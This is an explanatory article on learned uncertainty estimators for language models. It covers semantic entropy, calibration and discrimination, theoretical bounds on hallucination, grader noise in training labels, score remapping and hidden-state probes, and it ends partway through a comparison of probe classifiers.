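# Learned uncertainty estimators for language models: training, calibration and missed hallucinations

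## What is a learned uncertainty estimator?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce fluent answers whether or not the answers are right. A learned uncertainty estimator is a second, usually much smaller model that outputs the probability that a given answer is correct. Researchers train it on answers that people or another program have graded as correct or incorrect. Some estimators are separate from the language model, and others are a retrained part of it.

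Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example where a learned uncertainty estimator would be useful. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to give a date only if it knew. It replied "03-07" (3 July), then "15-06" and "01-01" on two more attempts. All three are wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Suppose an estimator gave "03-07" a score of 0.04 (an invented figure), meaning a 4% chance that the date is right. A program that received this score could withhold the date, look it up elsewhere or pass the question to a person.

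### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 make an answer with probability 0.36. Long answers get small products just because they have more tokens, so researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

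A language model usually picks each token by sampling, which means drawing it at random according to the computed probabilities. The same question can therefore produce three different birthdays. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, the draw follows the model's own probabilities, and near zero it almost always selects the most likely token.

A language model turns incoming text into output probabilities through a stack of processing stages called layers. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Nobody assigned meanings to the individual numbers, but many learned estimators start from them, on the premise that the hidden states of true and false answers lie in different regions. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language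 Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) point out that only someone who runs the model on their own machines can count on seeing its hidden states, since a commercial service may return only text.

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false, or that the text supplied to the model does not support. For example, a model might invent a person's birthday, or add a claim to a summary that is absent from the original document. The added claim is a hallucination even if it is true. Some researchers prefer a narrower term. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) single out "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with the random draw. In their example, a model is asked for the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions,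 it sometimes names the correct variant of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. They distinguish confabulations from errors that a model repeats every time because its training text contained them.

### Scores that need no labels

Several measures of uncertainty require no graded answers. The simplest is the probability the model assigns to its answer. Another is agreement, such as the number of matching answers in a sample of ten. A third is entropy, which measures how widely probability spreads over the possible outcomes. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and it grows as more outcomes share it evenly.

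Entropy over exact wordings has an obvious defect. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are three strings and one answer, and a measure that counts strings will report uncertainty where there is only variety of phrasing. Farquhar and colleagues built semantic entropy to remove this defect. Their method takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question (ten, in their main experiments).
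2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers go into one group if each implies the other in the context of the question; a further language model, GPT-3.5, makes this comparison.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy over groups, −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*), where *p*(*c*) is the probability of group *c*. Where a service hides token probabilities, the share of samples in each group serves as *p*(*c*).

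Each of the three birthdays forms its own group with a share of one third, so the entropy is ln 3, about 1.10, the highest value three samples can give. Three phrasings of "Paris" would score zero. In one published example, Llama 2 Chat 70B described the protein stard10 as a regulator of a growth pathway. Asked again, it produced text about the cell's skeleton, then cell division, then fat metabolism. The reference answer describes stard10 as a lipid transfer protein. Because the model's answers differed in meaning, their semantic entropy was high, and the method correctly flagged the answer without access to the reference.

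### What labels add

Entropy is not a probability, so answers with an entropy of 1.10 might be right one time in twenty or one time in two. To find out which, someone has to grade a batch of them. These grades, called labels, also make it possible to use signals that nobody could interpret by hand. For example, nobody knows in advance what the 1,000th number in a hidden state implies about a date of birth, but a training procedure can use labels to find out whether that number helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

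There is a theoretical reason to expect labels to matter. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper with the birthday question, notes that a language model first learns from huge amounts of fluent text in which no statement is labelled true or false. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) studies whether a detector could learn from correct statements alone. In its mathematical framework, such a detector typically cannot succeed, but one that also receives false statements labelled as false can, for every countable collection of possible languages. This result concerns what is possible in principle and leaves open how many false examples a working detector needs and what happens when some labels are mistaken.

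Labels also take work to produce, though a human doesn't have to do it. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) trains its detector on grades from another language model, which compares each answer with reference evidence. Kang and colleagues rate methods trained on labels as strong performers that may transfer poorly to other subjects and models. They rate methods without training as less accurate but more robust when the questions change. The two approaches can also be combined, since a learned estimator can take entropy as one of its inputs.

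### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are separate qualities of an estimator. Calibration is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the answers are correct. If an estimator rates 100 answers at 80% and 80 of them are correct, it is calibrated at that level. Discrimination is how well it ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. An estimator that rates every correct answer at 99% and every incorrect answer at 90% discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because none of the answers it rates at 90% are correct.

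An estimator can also be calibrated but fail to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. This happens if it gives every answer the same score, equal to the overall share of correct answers. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) mentions a similar case, a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every day. The forecast is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

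Researchers usually report discrimination as AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a random incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. Estimators trained on labelled answers do not always score higher than methods that use no labels. Farquhar and colleagues averaged AUROC over 30 combinations of five question datasets and six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy scored 0.790, entropy over wordings 0.691, and a simple learned estimator 0.687. The learned estimator took a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's final hidden state and turned it into a probability. It was rather basic and had only a few hundred training questions per dataset, so its score is weak evidence of how well a better one could do. AUROC also measures only ranking, so semantic entropy did not have to produce calibrated probabilities.

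### The generator and the judge

The definition of calibration above applies to an estimator that judges answers. Kalai and Vempala instead apply the term to the language model itself as a generator of text. They call a generator calibrated if, for any probability *z*, the pieces of information it produces with probability *z* make up, on average, a fraction *z* of naturally occurring text. This definition compares the model's probabilities with how often information appears in text, regardless of whether individual outputs are true.

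Another invented example shows how often a perfectly calibrated generator can be wrong. Suppose real text contains ten true reports about who ate what for lunch, each appearing a tenth of the time. A generator spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 possible lunch reports, including the ten true ones, so each has a probability of one in a thousand. The average real frequency across those 1,000 reports is also one in a thousand, so the generator is perfectly calibrated even though 99% of what it generates is false.

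Training partly improves on this by letting the model move the reports it has seen into a separate group with higher probability. The unseen reports, true and false, stay in one group because nothing in the training text separates them. Calibration then requires the model to give that group about as much total probability as its true reports have in real text. Since false lunch reports vastly outnumber true ones, nearly all of that probability goes to false reports.

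How much probability is that? Here Kalai and Vempala use an old statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good: the share of observations that turned up exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be something new. Their theorem then puts a floor under the rate of false statements. With a probability of at least 99% over training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts seen exactly once) − (miscalibration) − (two correction terms).

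One correction is 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods, which is tiny when possible falsehoods far outnumber facts. The other is 7/√*n* for *n* training documents, or 0.007 for a million. If half of all lunch reports appear exactly once in the training documents, about half of the lunch reports a calibrated generator produces should be false.

The theorem assumes training text without errors, at most one such fact per document, and unseen claims that are all about equally likely to be true. Real text is messier, which mostly makes hallucination worse. A more important limit is that the theorem covers only arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a rule. It doesn't explain why models get arithmetic wrong, or why they invent titles of books and articles when real titles tend to appear in many places. Something else must cause those errors.

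Calibration is still not a design flaw, because predicting text and generating it are different jobs, as Kalai and Vempala stress. A phone keyboard is right to offer "sandwich" after "had a tuna". But using the same probabilities to write whole sentences about named people and their lunches produces fabrications. Pretraining, the first stage of training, rewards prediction, and Kalai and colleagues show why this leads to some calibration. If shifting probability towards or away from a large group of statements would improve the predictions, training has not finished and will make that shift.

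Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem experimentally. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the previous one, on 10,000 film records. As the share of records seen once rose from zero to 100%, the rate of false records rose from about zero to about 50%. (The theorem allows a rate below the share seen once because miscalibration also rose.) They then deliberately made calibration worse by repeating some training examples. In T5-Small, a small language model that they fine-tuned on invented biographies, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8 to 10%. These experiments used small models and tidy synthetic facts, but they show that a generator can hallucinate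 less as its calibration gets worse. An estimator gets no such benefit, because worse calibration only makes its probabilities less accurate.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses a hybrid of the two senses. It treats the spread of a model's sampled meanings as the model's confidence and checks that confidence against correct answers. On four datasets of open-ended questions, models with no training beyond pretraining do remarkably well on this test. The paper also notes that a model can be perfectly accurate and still have a high calibration error. For example, a model whose most common answer is always right but appears in only six of ten samples would have 100% accuracy but 60% confidence.

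### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem in 2025 to models that respond to prompts and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. They derive this by relating generation to classification. Their classifier sorts an even mixture of valid statements and random errors by whether the model gives each statement a probability above some cut-off. The model generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate, minus the model's miscalibration and a term that is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones. The classifier can hardly beat chance on a birthday absent from the training data, which has 364 wrong dates and one right one.

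The theorem does not imply that hallucination is inevitable. A system that answers only from a fixed table and a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", would never hallucinate. The theorem allows this because such a system would be a badly calibrated generator of text. Models are trained further after pretraining, so the question is why that training has not made them say "I don't know" more often.

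They attribute this to how tests are graded. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guessed birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, and an abstention scores zero, so guessing is always at least as good. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined are graded this way. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, its model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly and abstained on 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini would rank lower on accuracy alone, with 22% correct, but it answered 26% wrongly and abstained on 52%.

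The arithmetic showing that tests can reward guessing is sound, but there is less evidence that models hallucinate because developers tune them to such tests. The SimpleQA figures show that accuracy can conceal errors, but they come from two models that differ in many respects, so they don't show what caused the errors. The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering beats abstaining only if the answer has more than a 90% chance of being right. To follow this rule, a system needs an estimate of that chance for each answer, which is what a learned estimator outputs.

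The estimator's task is also easier than the generator's. It needs only some sign that the model has no particular date to offer for Kalai's birthday, such as different answers over three attempts, and doesn't need the correct date. OpenAI similarly points out that a small model that has learned no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned a little has to estimate its chance of answering correctly each time.

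### Uncertainty is not error

Low confidence and wrong answers occur together often enough to make all these methods useful, but either can occur without the other. Some questions have several good answers. If a model is asked to name a city in France, its sampled answers will differ, yet all of them may be correct. Kang and colleagues call this aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question or the data, and distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model lacks. Entropy over sampled answers mixes the two. It can also be too high when answers differ only in detail. Llama 2 Chat 70B correctly dated the launch of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service to 1 October 1998, but some of the further samples gave only the year. Semantic entropy flagged the correct answer because it put the full date and the year in different groups.

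Errors made with little uncertainty are more troublesome. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but in ten trials the model returned either 2 or 3. Ten samples that fall on only two answers have a semantic entropy of at most 0.69, compared with 2.30 if all ten had differed, so the score looks fairly reassuring even though every answer is wrong. A misconception the model learned from its training text can be worse still, because all ten samples may agree. Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy does not address errors of this sort.

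A learned estimator trains on answers graded as right or wrong, so in principle it can catch a wrong answer even when the model repeats it in every sample. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their hidden-state classifier could detect errors other than confabulations. But a learned estimator can catch these repeated errors only if the graders marked them as wrong and the patterns in the graded answers hold for later questions.

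## How is an estimator trained?

To train an estimator, researchers collect questions, have a language model answer them, grade the answers, extract features from each answer, fit a predictor to the grades, and test it on answers not used for fitting. Most problems start with the grading, because the predictor learns to reproduce the grades even when they are wrong.

### From questions to a fitted predictor

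The questions usually come from public benchmarks, which supply a reference answer for each one. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) uses a training set of about 20,000 examples from 16 benchmarks. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) uses only SQuAD v2, which pairs each question with a Wikipedia passage. Some of the questions can't be answered from the passage, and the correct response to those is to say so.

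Both groups generated answers by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so each question gets one repeatable answer. An alternative is to sample many answers, grade each one, and label the question with the majority grade. The two methods can produce different labels when a model's answers vary. If the greedy answer is right but 11 of 20 samples are wrong, the question is labeled correct under the greedy method and incorrect under the majority method. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes both methods and uses greedy answers for its main results.

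Features are the numbers the predictor receives as input. They can be as simple as one entropy score per answer. Kapoor and colleagues started from the model's last-layer hidden state after it had read the question and the proposed answer. Salehmohamed and colleagues stored the hidden states of Llama 2 7B at all 32 layers, for up to 96 tokens. That takes about 25 megabytes per answer, or roughly 375 gigabytes for 15,000 answers.

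The predictor may be a weighted sum or a neural network, and training it doesn't take an enormous number of graded answers. In experiments by Kapoor and colleagues on Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, 1,000 graded answers were almost as useful as 20,000, and adding more helped less after about 5,000.

A predictor with thousands of inputs can memorise its training answers, so researchers hold some answers back for testing. In the study by Salehmohamed and colleagues, the simplest probe (a small classifier that reads hidden states) had an AUROC of 0.95 on about 10,000 answers from its training pool and 0.74 on 5,000 new answers.

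Kapoor and colleagues also held back 2,000 examples for temperature scaling, a final adjustment that divides the estimator's log-odds by a constant. With a constant of 2, an output of 0.9 becomes 0.75. Moving outputs toward 0.5 in this way reduces overconfidence without changing how the estimator ranks answers.

### Why fitting produces probabilities

Fitting means adjusting the predictor until its average loss on the training answers is as low as possible. The usual loss is cross-entropy. If the predictor outputs *q*, the loss is −ln *q* for a correct answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

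Suppose the only feature is a score with three levels, and there are 50 graded answers at each level. At the low level 10 are correct, at the middle level 30, and at the high level 45. The predictor sees only the level, so it must give the same output to all 50 answers that share one. At the low level its average loss is

−0.2 ln *q* − 0.8 ln(1 − *q*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.2/*q* = 0.8/(1 − *q*), so *q* = 0.2, where the loss is 0.50. An output of 0.5 would raise the loss to 0.69, and an output of 0.05 would raise it to 0.64. The same calculation gives 0.6 for the middle level and 0.9 for the high one. In each case, the loss is lowest when the output equals the share of correct answers.

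Statisticians call a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. Its average is lowest only when the stated probability equals the true one. The squared difference between output and grade, known as the Brier score, is another. The absolute difference isn't proper. Its average is lowest when the output equals the more common grade, so it would push the three outputs to 0, 1 and 1.

The predictor is therefore trained to estimate the probability that an answer is correct *given its features*. Ten of the fifty low-level answers are correct, so 0.2 is the right output for all fifty until someone finds a feature that separates the correct ones from the other forty. With hidden states, practically no two answers have identical features, so the predictor has to generalise from similar answers and only approximates this probability.

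Small changes to the loss also move the target. Salehmohamed and colleagues predict the probability of hallucination, and they give hallucinated answers extra weight to make up for their smaller number. Suppose a quarter of the answers are hallucinated, so each one counts three times. An answer with a 25% chance of being a hallucination then gets an output of 0.5. They also soften the grades from 1 and 0 to 0.975 and 0.025, which turns a probability of 0.9 into 0.88. Both adjustments have sensible motives, but the outputs are no longer plain probabilities. This may be part of the reason why their five probes had calibration errors of 0.10 to 0.21 on new answers. (The measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the observed rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, with fuller bins counting for more.)

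### What a lenient grader teaches

Suppose the grader in the three-level example labels 10% of the wrong answers "correct". About four of the 40 wrong answers at the low level then get that label.

| Score level | Truly correct, of 50 | Fitted output | Graded correct, on average | New fitted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 0.20 | 14 | 0.28 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.60 | 32 | 0.64 |
| High | 45 | 0.90 | 45.5 | 0.91 |

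A lenient grader, which passes some wrong answers, makes the estimator overconfident, mostly where the model is usually wrong. The estimate rises by eight percentage points at the low level but only one at the high level, where there are few wrong answers to pass. More labels don't correct this error. With 50,000 answers per level, the outputs would be even closer to 0.28, 0.64 and 0.91. If the same grader also marks the held-out answers, the estimator will look perfectly calibrated.

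A harsh grader lowers the estimator's outputs. If it fails 10% of correct answers but makes no other errors, outputs of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 fall to 0.18, 0.54 and 0.81, with the largest drop where the model is most often right. Many graders err in both directions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a grader that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. That grader would change the same three outputs to 0.42, 0.66 and 0.84, so the estimator would be overconfident when the true probability is low and underconfident when it is high.

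If both error rates are known, it is possible to undo the distortion. Let *s* be the share of right answers that the grader passes (its sensitivity) and *t* the share of wrong answers that it fails (its specificity). When a fraction *p* of answers is truly correct, the grader passes a fraction *sp* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (pass rate + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1).

For the lenient grader, *s* is 1 and *t* is 0.9, so a pass rate of 0.28 becomes 0.18/0.9, or 0.2 again. The paper applies this kind of correction to a model's overall accuracy and estimates *s* and *t* from a batch of answers that humans have also graded. Applying it to an estimator's outputs requires the stronger assumption that the grader errs equally often at every score level. This assumption may well be false, since some wrong answers are more convincing than others.

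In all these examples the three levels keep their order, so uniform grading errors harm calibration but not discrimination. Errors tied to particular kinds of answer are worse. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) distinguishes random label noise from bias, where a grader consistently mislabels specific combinations of question and answer. If a grader tends to pass wrong answers that are long, an estimator trained on its labels will learn to treat length as a sign of correctness.

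### Choosing a grader

The simplest grader is exact match, which passes an answer only if it is identical to the reference. It rejects "It's Paris" when the reference is "Paris". A looser version passes any answer that contains the reference, but it would pass "Charles Dickens, not Anthony Trollope" when the reference is "Anthony Trollope".

Grading answers by word overlap is an intermediate option. A popular measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order and converts its length to a score between 0 and 1. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes an earlier convention of accepting any answer that scores above 0.3, and argues for dropping it because models differ in how wordy they are and an acronym may share no words with the full name. The convention would wrongly reject "The capital of France is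 the city of Paris" when the reference answer is "Paris" (a score of 0.2), and wrongly accept "6 June 1945" when the reference answer is "6 June 1944" (a score of 0.67).

A language model used as a grader can handle paraphrases, and it is usually instructed to compare the answer with the reference. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* never asks the grading model to judge the answer on its own, which should help keep that model's misconceptions out of the labels. It also uses Qwen2.5-32B to grade the training answers and Llama 3.1 70B to grade the test answers, so that an estimator can't score well just by learning one grader's tendencies. But a language model's grade may change with the wording of the instructions or from one run to the next, as *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* points out.

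*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) compared these graders with human grades on 300 questions from two datasets, TriviaQA and AmbigQA, answered by four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA, exact match was among the worst graders. ROUGE-L was mediocre with the conventional cut-off of 0.3, but with a cut-off of 0.1 it was among the best, along with two language models, GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B itself. The ranking changed with the dataset and the model, so a cut-off that works in one published experiment can't be relied on in another.

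Human grading is the standard for all of this, but it is also imperfect. Ilia and Aziz had two people grade some of the answers and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.88 on TriviaQA and 0.75 on deliberately ambiguous questions, where at least some of the "errors" in any set of labels are differences of opinion.

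The larger problem is that few researchers check automatic graders against humans. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation, published between 2020 and 2026. Automatic graders supplied labels in 61 of them, and only 14 of those papers compared the grader with humans. Kapoor and colleagues made this comparison and judged a language model to be an effective substitute. Salehmohamed and colleagues trained on the verdicts of Mistral 7B, a model about as large as the one it was grading, and they acknowledge that its biases may have entered the labels. Ilia and Aziz found that about 100 human grades per setting were enough to tell good graders from bad ones, so the check takes little work.

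### Semantic entropy as a substitute

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, train a probe on labels that don't require grading answers for correctness. For each question, they generate a greedy answer and store a hidden state from it. They then sample ten more answers at a temperature of 1, compute the semantic entropy of those ten, and label the question as having high or low entropy. They choose the cut-off that makes entropies within each group as similar as possible. The probe learns to predict the label from the stored hidden state. Once trained, it needs no extra samples, and one version reads the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model answers.

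The training questions need no reference answers, so any suitable set of questions can be used. Kossen and colleagues argue that entropy should be easier to find in hidden states than correctness, because entropy is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on outside facts and noisy grades. Their entropy probes carried over to new datasets better than probes trained on correctness, but performed worse than methods that draw fresh samples each time.

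The probe outputs the probability that semantic entropy is high, and converting that into a probability of error still requires graded answers. Like semantic entropy itself, the probe also tends to miss mistakes that the model repeats across samples, such as DeepSeek-V3's miscounts of the letter D.

### Truth Anchoring

It takes fewer resources to keep an existing score and use grades only to learn what its values mean. This is the three-level example with a continuous score. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Srey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calls the method Truth Anchoring and begins with two propositions about why raw scores fail.

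The first connects AUROC to mutual information, which measures how much knowing the score *S* reduces uncertainty about correctness *C*. It is zero when the two are independent. If *p* is the share of correct answers, then

|AUROC − ½| ≤ √( *I*(*C*, *S*) / (2*p*(1 − *p*)) ).

The proof compares the score distributions of correct and wrong answers. Let δ be the distance between them, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. AUROC differs from one half by at most δ. Pinsker's inequality then shows that the mutual information is at least 2*p*(1 − *p*)δ². Solving for δ gives the bound.

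With half the answers correct and mutual information of 0.005, AUROC must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so the score ranks answers poorly. The bound is loose and allows any AUROC once mutual information reaches 0.125, less than a fifth of its maximum of ln 2. High mutual information also doesn't guarantee good ranking. If correct answers get middling scores and wrong answers get extreme ones, the score is informative but its AUROC can still be 0.5.

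In the second proposition, Srey and colleagues construct a model whose entropy carries no information about whether an answer is right. For every question the model has two possible answers, one right and one wrong, each with probability one half. The answers share their opening tokens, differ at one point, and continue predictably from there. Along either answer, the entropy of the next token is ln 2 at the point where they differ and zero everywhere else. Right and wrong answers therefore get identical scores, and the mutual information between score and correctness is zero. Srey and colleagues then mix in any other model, such as a real one, with a small weight λ. The mutual information is then at most *h*(λ) + λ ln 2, where *h*(λ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability λ. This bound goes to zero as λ does, so entropy can be made arbitrarily uninformative.

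The construction proves that such models can exist but gives little evidence of how common they are. Every question in it is a coin toss, whereas some questions are easier than others for real models, and entropy is useful largely because it tends to be lower on the easy ones. Srey and colleagues measured an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.87 for raw entropy in 14 of 15 pairings of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen-3-4B on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, where it was 0.34.

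A small neural network converts the raw score, its only input, into a probability. It has three hidden layers of 32 units and is trained on graded answers with cross-entropy loss. A second loss term rewards the network for assigning higher probabilities to correct answers than to wrong ones. This term isn't a proper scoring rule, and Srey and colleagues found that its effect on calibration was unstable.

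They tested ten scores on five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and three datasets, which makes 150 combinations. ECE fell in 142 of them. Averaged over the ten scores for Ministral-3-8B, it fell from 0.27 to 0.10 on TriviaQA, from 0.33 to 0.06 on the science questions of SciQ, and from 0.35 to 0.14 on PopQA. The average AUROC rose much less, from 0.70 to 0.73, 0.64 to 0.70 and 0.77 to 0.80. Individual results vary far more than these averages suggest:

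| Model and dataset | Raw score | ECE before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B, TriviaQA | Entropy | 0.53 → 0.06 | 0.74 → 0.74 |
| Ministral-3-8B, TriviaQA | Entropy | 0.25 → 0.14 | 0.83 → 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SciQ | Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.38 → 0.03 | 0.48 → 0.48 |
| Gemma-2-9B, PopQA | Change in hidden states between layers | 0.50 → 0.02 | 0.18 → 0.82 |
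| Llama-3.1-8B, SciQ | Semantic entropy | 0.58 → 0.04 | 0.49 → 0.75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | Confidence stated in words | 0.08 → 0.30 | 0.95 → 0.95 |

Some of the improvement in ECE is easy to get, because the "before" figure for entropy depends on how entropy is scaled to the range from 0 to 1. The last row is a real failure, because a good score became much worse calibrated, possibly because Srey and colleagues use AUROC on validation data to decide when to stop training. If a score already ranks well, its AUROC has little room to improve, so training may stop before the probabilities have settled.

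### What remapping can't repair

A mapping that always gives higher scores higher probabilities preserves the ranking of answers, so it can't change AUROC. It can greatly improve calibration, which depends only on attaching the right probability to each score. In the clearest example, Gemma's judgement of its own answers on SciQ had an ECE of 0.03 after remapping, but still ranked them no better than chance.

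AUROC can rise only when the mapping changes the order of the answers. On PopQA it rose from 0.18 to 0.82 because the raw score ranked answers backwards, and reversing the score by hand would also have given 0.82. For semantic entropy on SciQ, reversal would have gained almost nothing, so the mapping must have found a more complicated pattern. The starting value of 0.49 is odd, given the average of 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy, and something in this implementation may have scrambled the order. On TriviaQA with Ministral-3-8B, six of the ten scores had exactly the same AUROC before and after the mapping, and two scores accounted for nearly all of the average gain.

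Remapping a score cannot increase its mutual information with correctness, because answers with the same score must get the same output. In an example from Srey and colleagues, a model named Charles Dickens as the novelist who helped to introduce the pillar box, but the reference answer is Anthony Trollope. Remapping cut the confidence of the model's answer from 0.88 to 0.59. It also cut the confidence of a correct answer, "pinocytosis", from 0.63 to 0.42.

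Learning the mapping still takes a reasonable number of decent labels. With only eight, ECE on TriviaQA improved by 0.12 on average, but AUROC worsened by 0.07. On PopQA, AUROC fell by 0.51, which means the mapping reversed the order of most scores. When Srey and colleagues corrupted half of the training labels, the average improvement in ECE shrank from 0.27 to 0.22 on SciQ and from 0.22 to 0.06 on PopQA. Labels that are right only half the time push every output towards 0.5, which harms calibration little if about half of the answers are correct, but a lot if most are wrong.

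Improving discrimination requires additional inputs. Srey and colleagues found that feeding two different scores into the mapping could raise AUROC noticeably. They also compared Truth Anchoring with CUE, an earlier method that corrects a score using a second language model that reads the text. For Ministral-3-8B, Truth Anchoring reduced ECE by 0.22 and raised AUROC by 0.04, while CUE reduced ECE by 0.14 and raised AUROC by 0.07.

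## What kinds of estimator are there, and how well do they work on familiar data?

Converting a single score into a probability adds no information, so most learned estimators take richer inputs. Some use the language model's hidden states, some use its attention weights, and some use only the finished text. An estimator may predict whether a whole answer is right, whether a single claim in a long text is right, or whether the model can answer the question at all.

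Researchers usually test a new estimator first on held-out questions from the same datasets as its training questions. This is the easiest test it will face, and scores often fall on other datasets. Even these results can't be combined into a single ranking, because each group chose its own models, datasets and measures.

### The first estimators

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained an estimator that uses only the question. They gave a language model an extra output, called a head, that predicts P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. To get training targets, they sampled many answers to each question and counted how many were right. If 6 of 30 samples are right, the head should output 0.2. The head needs only one pass over the question, so a program can use it to decide whether to look something up before generating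 anything. But every answer to the same question gets the same score, so the head can't be used to separate good answers from bad ones. The head did well on tasks like those in its training data.

Kadavath and colleagues also showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and offered "yes" and "no" as options. The confidence score, called P(True), is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of the two options. It needs no labels, but it can also be the starting point for a learned estimator.

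Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network called SAPLMA to predict from a language model's hidden states whether a statement is true. It did better than giving the language model a few examples and asking it whether the statement was true. SAPLMA adds almost no computation, since the language model computes the hidden states anyway. However, it was trained on statements that the language model read but hadn't generated. Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional Truthfulness*, point out that this limits its use on freely generated answers.

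Kossen and colleagues' semantic entropy probes use a single hidden state to predict how much a model's sampled answers would disagree. Calculating semantic entropy directly takes five to ten times as much computation as generating one answer. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) quotes an earlier comparison of these probes with SAPLMA on Llama's responses in RAGTruth, a dataset of texts that models wrote from supplied documents. The semantic entropy probes had an AUROC of 0.809 and SAPLMA had 0.803, so the choice of training target made little difference there.

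### Why a simple classifier is often enough

Later probes were more complicated. Some track how hidden states change between layers, and others search for special subspaces. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, argue that much of this complexity is unnecessary. The mean shift, δ = μ₁ − μ₀, is the difference between the average hidden state of the hallucinated answers, μ₁, and that of the factual answers, μ₀. A new answer's position along the direction of δ is already a good indicator of whether it is a hallucination.

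They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with three datasets: TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, and two collections of dialogues, HaluEval and FaithDial. Averaged over the nine combinations, the results were:

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along the mean shift only | 0.834 |
| SAPLMA-style neural network | 0.919 |
| Discriminant analysis with shrinkage | 0.920 |
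| Logistic regression, no penalty on large weights | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a strong penalty | 0.952 |
| Average of five such regressions on different layers | 0.954 |

Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the hidden-state numbers into a probability, beat the SAPLMA-style network once the regression had a suitable penalty. A different neural network, trained on the most informative layer, came within 0.002 of logistic regression in every combination. The neural network should have had an advantage if hallucinated answers lay in a curved or scattered region of the hidden-state space.

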